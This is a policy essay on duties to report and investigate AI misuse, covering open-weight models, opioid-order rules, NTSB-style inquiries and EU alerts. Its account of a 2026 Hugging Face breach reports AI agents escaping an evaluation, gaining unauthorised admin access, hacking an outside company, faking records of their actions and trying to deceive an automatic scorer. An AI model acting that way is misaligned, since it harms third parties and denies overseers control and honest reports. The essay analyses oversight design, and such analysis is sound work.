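Such sharing would help with much more than distillation, since someone who asks one chatbot about a pathogen and another about equipment is also splitting a project between services. Toner warned that measures aimed only at distillation could take staff away from detecting cyberattacks or make products harder for honest customers to use. If sharing is voluntary, though, a company can keep quiet about an embarrassing failure. A legal duty to report would fix that, but heavy penalties could cause the over-reporting that Takáts described.

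### Who could report misuse of an open-weight model?

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its use or take it back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer can't trace a harmful act to its source either. The research organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, which releases open-weight models and is one of the companies that the American agencies accuse of distillation. Z.AI therefore has an interest in keeping open releases acceptable, but the framework describes their risks frankly.

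The framework proposes moving some responsibility to the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that use them. Both could check customers' identities and monitor use. The framework is industry guidance, not a draft reporting law, but each business it mentions could report something different.

Hugging Face and similar platforms can see who uploads a model and how it is described. They could report stolen weights, or a version that someone advertises as having no safeguards. This matters because most people can't modify a frontier model, but they can download one that an expert has altered. The platform won't know what people do with a model after they download it. Tse and colleagues add that the original model's rules on use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

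A company that runs open models for paying customers can see accounts and usually conversations, like a developer with a closed model, so lawmakers could reasonably give it the same duty to report. A cloud company that only rents out machines sees far less. The maker of an application built on an open model, such as a tutoring service, can monitor its own users but not anyone else's.

A business that adapts a model may also take on duties. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company becomes the provider of a model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But the framework acknowledges that nobody has settled who is responsible when a person modifies an open model to cause harm. None of these businesses will see the modification if that person makes it at home on their own computer.

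Open weights have benefits that can justify some of this loss of visibility. Researchers can look for flaws in an open-weight model without asking its developer, study its internal workings and check the developer's claims. Hospitals can keep sensitive data on their own machines, security teams can adapt a model to defend their networks, and speakers of neglected languages can improve its performance in those languages. Openness also spreads control over AI beyond a few companies and countries. However, outside scrutiny of a model's abilities does not reveal who is misusing it.

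### How long a duty on developers lasts

When open models catch up with closed ones, a person who wants to avoid a monitored service can download an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, on an index combining many benchmarks. In 2024, it had used a different method and estimated a lag of about a year. Neither estimate covers the models of 2026, and an open model can match closed ones in general ability but still trail them in a dangerous field such as biology.

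If the lag is between three months and a year, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model in January could be available to download between April and the following January. Until then, a duty on closed developers covers nearly everyone who can use that ability, but afterwards it covers only those who keep using closed models. Many will, because the largest open models still need expensive hardware and some wrongdoers are careless. Curbing distillation might lengthen the lag, though how much depends on whether Toner or the agencies are right.

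The lag also affects how much a slow theft is worth. If a thief needs 200 days to leak a model, an equally good one might be free by then.

Developers can also influence the timing. Z.AI first gave selected security companies access to its GLM-5.3 model, then offered it as an online service, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues describe leaving dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable protections, because users can't easily restore what the model never learned. Users can still supply the missing information with their request.

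### Before and after the weights get out

Inspectors are most useful before a loss. They can check who can read the weights, count the copies, and try to send a harmless file the size of the weights out of the building. They could also plant a hidden message in test answers to see whether the leak monitor catches it. For an open-weight model, the equivalent is to examine the model and its safeguards before release, since the developer cannot recall the copies afterward, even if ordered to.

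After a theft, investigators can learn how the weights got out by inspecting the developer, but not where they went. Other participants hold the evidence of where the weights went, and they can look for it only if somebody warns them. A prompt report from the developer could include the fingerprint questions for testing suspicious services and a digital signature of the files, which would let hosting platforms block exact copies. A thief could get around that block by changing the weights slightly. But as long as only one group has the weights, police have a chance of recovering every copy.

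A company may fail to report a copy of the model weights because it doesn't know about the copy or because its leaders are hiding it. An inspector can find the copy if the storage records are accurate. Otherwise, the authority will probably need a tip from someone who works at the company.

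## Who investigates an alarm, and can the two designs be combined?

A report of suspected misuse achieves little unless someone investigates whether the suspicion is right. Lawmakers can leave the investigation to the company that noticed the suspected misuse, give it to a public authority, or split it between them. Most AI reporting laws hardly address who should investigate, but American rules on opioid sales tell wholesalers what to do after noticing a suspicious order.

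### Report the order, then hold it

Wholesalers of controlled drugs in the United States must run a system that identifies suspicious orders, and must report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). An order may be suspicious because of its size or frequency, or because it departs from the customer's usual pattern. As Judge Pillard explained in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), a wholesaler that reports an order and refuses to ship it doesn't have to investigate. Before shipping the order, it must determine that the drugs are unlikely to reach the black market. The report needs only basic information, since DEA investigators combine reports from the whole supply chain.

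A wholesaler may also investigate first and report only the orders that still look suspicious. Masters Pharmaceutical chose this approach after paying $500,000 in 2009 to settle earlier charges. Its software held any order that took a pharmacy above its highest monthly total of the previous six months. Staff then had to call the pharmacy, verify its explanation and obtain a list of what it had recently dispensed.

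The DEA found hundreds of times when staff neither reported a held order nor followed this procedure. Staff deleted some orders, reduced others until they no longer triggered a hold, and shipped others "with reservation". One pharmacy explained that it served two small nursing homes, and Masters had no record that anyone had asked for their names. The DEA revoked the company's registration, which it needed to sell controlled drugs, and the court upheld the decision.

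An administrative judge had earlier sided with the company on most of this, reasoning that it had to report only orders it found likely to reach the black market. The DEA's head replied that suspicion requires far less evidence than likelihood. This would matter for AI too, because a company that investigates before it reports can gradually turn a duty to report suspicions into a duty to report only what it has proved.

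The rule does not guarantee success. It was already in force when American deaths from prescription painkillers more than quadrupled after 1999, and the DEA took until 2015 to revoke Masters's registration. Its most useful feature for AI is that, by default, the customer doesn't get the drugs while the suspicion lasts.

### What an AI or cloud company would have to do

An equivalent duty for AI could have four parts, which would begin once a company had a reasonable suspicion:

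- Preserve the conversations, login records, payment details and, for a cloud company, records of the machines the customer used.
- Look for linked accounts, for instance ones that share a payment card or a device.
- Suspend the account, or hold the order for computing power, until the company has dispelled the suspicion.
- Report the suspicion promptly, and later report what the company checked and found.

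Refusing to serve the customer would not be enough. The DEA can still visit a pharmacy after a wholesaler refuses its order, but when an AI company bans an account, the best evidence is usually on the company's own servers, and routine deletion may destroy it. American law already addresses this problem for child sexual abuse material by requiring providers to preserve content for a year after they report it to the national tipline.

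Searching for linked accounts is legally riskier in the United States, because the Fourth Amendment limits searches that the government compels. A law could reduce that risk by requiring the company to compare only payment and login records, and leaving the linked accounts' content to investigators with a warrant.

Suspension would work better for a cloud company than for a chatbot provider. Cloud staff can hold an order for 4,000 chips for two days while they check who owns the customer. A chatbot user has often received the dangerous answer before anyone notices, so a suspension prevents only later ones. The law would also need an exception for accounts that the police want to keep open and watch.

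The threshold for suspension determines how many innocent users lose access. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million accounts, suspending everyone the automatic filter flagged would cut off about 100,000 innocent users. Waiting until human reviewers had confirmed the suspicion would reduce that to about 1,000. Suspending a customer can also affect people who depend on its services. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case, the developer exempts customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, when it restricts everyone else. A cloud company could similarly keep a hospital's existing machines running while it holds an order for new ones.

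### Powers for the authority

A company can't credibly investigate its own leaders or demand records from its competitors. A public authority could do both if the law allowed it, but California's SB 53 mostly doesn't. Under the text the Legislature passed, the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from frontier developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public, so a warning from a cloud company's billing clerk could go unread. A developer that later discovers an incident was much worse than it first reported may amend its report, but doesn't have to.

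LawAI proposes to let the office compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish what it finds. The office could also send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. The California Department of Justice and other agencies already have general powers to investigate, but LawAI thinks AI incidents need powers designed for them.

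Directing a developer to answer particular questions seems especially useful, because its engineers know the systems and can search them quickly, while the authority decides what they look for. But the engineers may search less carefully where the answer might embarrass their employer, so the authority would still need its own experts to check a sample of their work. Five years of preserved evidence would also include the private conversations of people the investigation cleared, and a law could require companies to delete these earlier.

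An investigator needs more than legal powers. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say that a government body receiving safety information should be able to keep it secure, understand it, act on it, and do so impartially. They suggest that specialised agencies might be better placed to receive some reports, such as those on cybersecurity or biology. Sending reports to different agencies could separate related evidence of covert misuse, because a group might ask one chatbot about a pathogen and another about breaking into a laboratory's computers. A single office could instead receive all reports, look for connections, and pass each case to the right specialists.

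### The model of an air crash inquiry

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the United States. Its investigators can enter a crash site, take the flight recorders and compel people to testify. Airlines and aircraft makers supply technical staff, who work under the board's direction. The board determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or make rules, and American courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. These limits are meant to make people more willing to explain their mistakes.

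METR has called for something similar, on a voluntary basis, for AI agents. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones more deeply, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader's comment on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that the law should require NTSB-level access after sufficiently severe incidents if companies don't offer it.

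The NTSB model fits accidents better than covert misuse. If the Attorney General finds that an intentional crime may have caused a crash, the FBI takes over the lead from the NTSB. The rule that a safety report can't be used in a lawsuit is also unlikely to persuade someone who has concealed a crime to be candid. After a case of misuse, a board could still find out why a company's monitoring failed while the police looked for the people responsible. The board and the police would have to agree on who handled the evidence first, because an interview for the safety investigation can spoil a prosecution.

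### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

The investigations into the July 2026 Hugging Face breach are the best available test of how much investigators can learn when an AI company cooperates voluntarily. OpenAI investigated the breach itself and invited METR and Redwood Research to conduct another investigation. The reports were 37 and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

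| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to late July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the material from 7 July onwards |
| Subject | How the agents broke in, why safeguards failed and what to change | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Access | Its own staff, records and systems | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
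| Not examined or not settled | It was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents | The safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and OpenAI's own investigation; whether agents had altered some records |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) contains the most important findings for a duty to investigate, because it covers the weeks before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation, and the people on call advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. It took the service offline and fixed the flaw, but resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging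 Face's systems four days later.

A rule like the one on drug orders would have required OpenAI to stop the evaluation on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, until it had explained the alert. That might have prevented the attack, but when OpenAI did pause and investigate in early July, the agents soon found another way out. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the message board. A duty to investigate therefore has to specify which questions the company must answer before it resumes, because finding and fixing the broken part may not be enough.

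OpenAI also didn't on its own connect its agents to the attack. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the address of an OpenAI server. An authority that received prompt reports from both companies could have compared the same evidence, possibly sooner.

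METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how much its inquiry depended on OpenAI. Three investigators planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they noted the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. To test the larger set, they chose 100 messages at random and traced each to the agent that wrote it. They estimated from this that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the main message board. This was a good check on whether the company had given them a complete record, and a law could make it standard.

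Other doubts remained. More than 7% of the transcripts contained some faked records of the agents' actions, though the ones investigators found were small and easy to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control to edit it, and METR couldn't rule out that they had done so. The AI agents that helped with the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. An authority could reduce this problem by using another company's model, if the developer's secrets could be protected.

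The outside inquiry still added a different explanation of the agents' behavior. OpenAI's report describes them as trying to steal the solutions to their tests, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The difference matters in practice because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that were trying to deceive the scorer.

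METR's investigators weren't allowed to examine why the earlier warnings hadn't led OpenAI to act, which is what a regulator would most want to know. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that, with a few stated exceptions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgement calls. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to worry about being invited back. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

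OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate because the attack was already public and nobody had ordered it. If an executive had secretly directed the agents, OpenAI might have cooperated much less.

### An alert that can start an inspection

The EU AI Act contains a mechanism for turning a warning into an inspection. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

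- A general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
- A model meets the conditions for systemic risk, for example because its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it.

The second ground could help expose hidden training, because it lets the panel alert the Commission to a powerful model that its developer hasn't declared. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its inspection powers to demand documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

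This filter should reduce the problem of weak reports, because experts would assess a warning before the Commission spent its limited time on it. The developer would also know that the inspection had a stated reason. But the panel has to hear about a problem first, and Article 90 doesn't require cloud companies, chip sellers or employees to tell it anything. The Hugging Face breach didn't test the mechanism, because OpenAI itself informed the AI Office. The alert also concerns the risk from a model, so it suits a dangerous undeclared model much better than a single person who misuses a popular chatbot.

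A combined law could supply the missing part by sending participants' reports to such a panel. The gain for inspectors could be large. In the earlier example, an inspector who examined 500 of a company's 100,000 projects at random had about a 2.5% chance of picking one of the five that were covert misuse. Suppose an employee reports that something is wrong in one department, which has 1,000 projects, including all five. If the inspector examines 500 of those, the chance rises to about 97%:

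1 − (1 − 500/1,000)⁵ ≈ 0.97

False reports reduce this advantage. If the inspector receives ten such tips, only one of which is right, and divides the effort equally among them, the chance falls to about 23%. That is still nine times better than choosing at random. With a hundred tips and only one correct, the chance would be about 2.5%, the same as choosing at random, so the reports would add nothing. The number of weak reports therefore matters as much in a combined system as under a reporting duty alone.

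Inspectors should also reserve some time for visits not prompted by a tip. If they inspected only after tips, a company whose staff were too frightened or loyal to report it could expect never to be inspected.

### One plot, four ways to hide it

Suppose three people want an AI model's help to shut down a regional power grid, and one of them is a senior manager at an AI company. The law requires the company to declare its data centres and chips, requires all participants to report suspicions, and gives an authority the right to inspect. The plotters could run the model in four ways:

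| | The developer hosts the model | The plotters have hidden weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared compute** | They use false accounts on the public service. The developer could notice first. An inspector would see how the monitoring works, but probably not these accounts. A combined system adds a search for linked accounts at other AI companies. | They run a stolen copy on rented cloud machines. The developer could notice the theft first, and the cloud company might then notice an odd customer. An inspector would see an unexplained copy in the developer's records. A combined system adds a way to connect the theft to the customer. |
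| **Hidden compute** | The manager has the company run the model at an undeclared site. A technician could notice first. An inspector would find the declared sites in order, but might discover that some chips were missing. A combined system adds an address and the power to enter. | They run a stolen copy on their own server. The developer could notice the theft first, and later perhaps a friend would notice the plot. An inspector would see nothing after the theft. A combined system adds a way to identify the copy if police find the server. |

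When the misuse is carried out through false accounts, a reporting duty helps more than inspection. The developer flags one account, preserves its records and finds four others that used the same payment card. It suspends them and reports the case. The authority then asks other AI companies about the card, and one of them finds an account that has been asking about the equipment in a particular substation. Without the power to question other companies, the authority would have known only half of the plan. Inspection alone would probably have revealed that the developer's monitoring was weak, but not who was exploiting it.

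The stolen copy on rented machines is harder to find. The developer reports an unexplained copy of the weights, and the authority warns cloud companies. Thousands of customers may have rented machines large enough to run it, so the warning alone doesn't identify the plotters. A cloud company could hold new orders from customers whose ownership it can't verify, as a wholesaler holds an order for opioids. If the plotters refuse to explain themselves and leave, the company reports that too. The authority still needs a warrant to inspect the machines and may lack the evidence to get one. If the plotters have convincing identity documents, the cloud company probably won't hold their order.

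The two designs help each other most when a site is undeclared. A technician might report the site's address without proof of what the machines are for, while an inspector might know that the company bought 64 more chips than it declared but not where they are. Together these facts might persuade a judge to issue a warrant without telling the company. Either fact alone would be easier to explain away, since the technician could have misunderstood the project and the chips could be sitting in a warehouse. The system still depends on the technician, who would need a reporting channel the manager doesn't control.

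The plotters have a stolen copy on a private server, so they leave almost no further evidence for an inspector or an AI company to find. If the developer reports the theft promptly, police might catch them before they start. After that, the authority has to hope that one of the three changes their mind, or that someone close to them hears about the plan.
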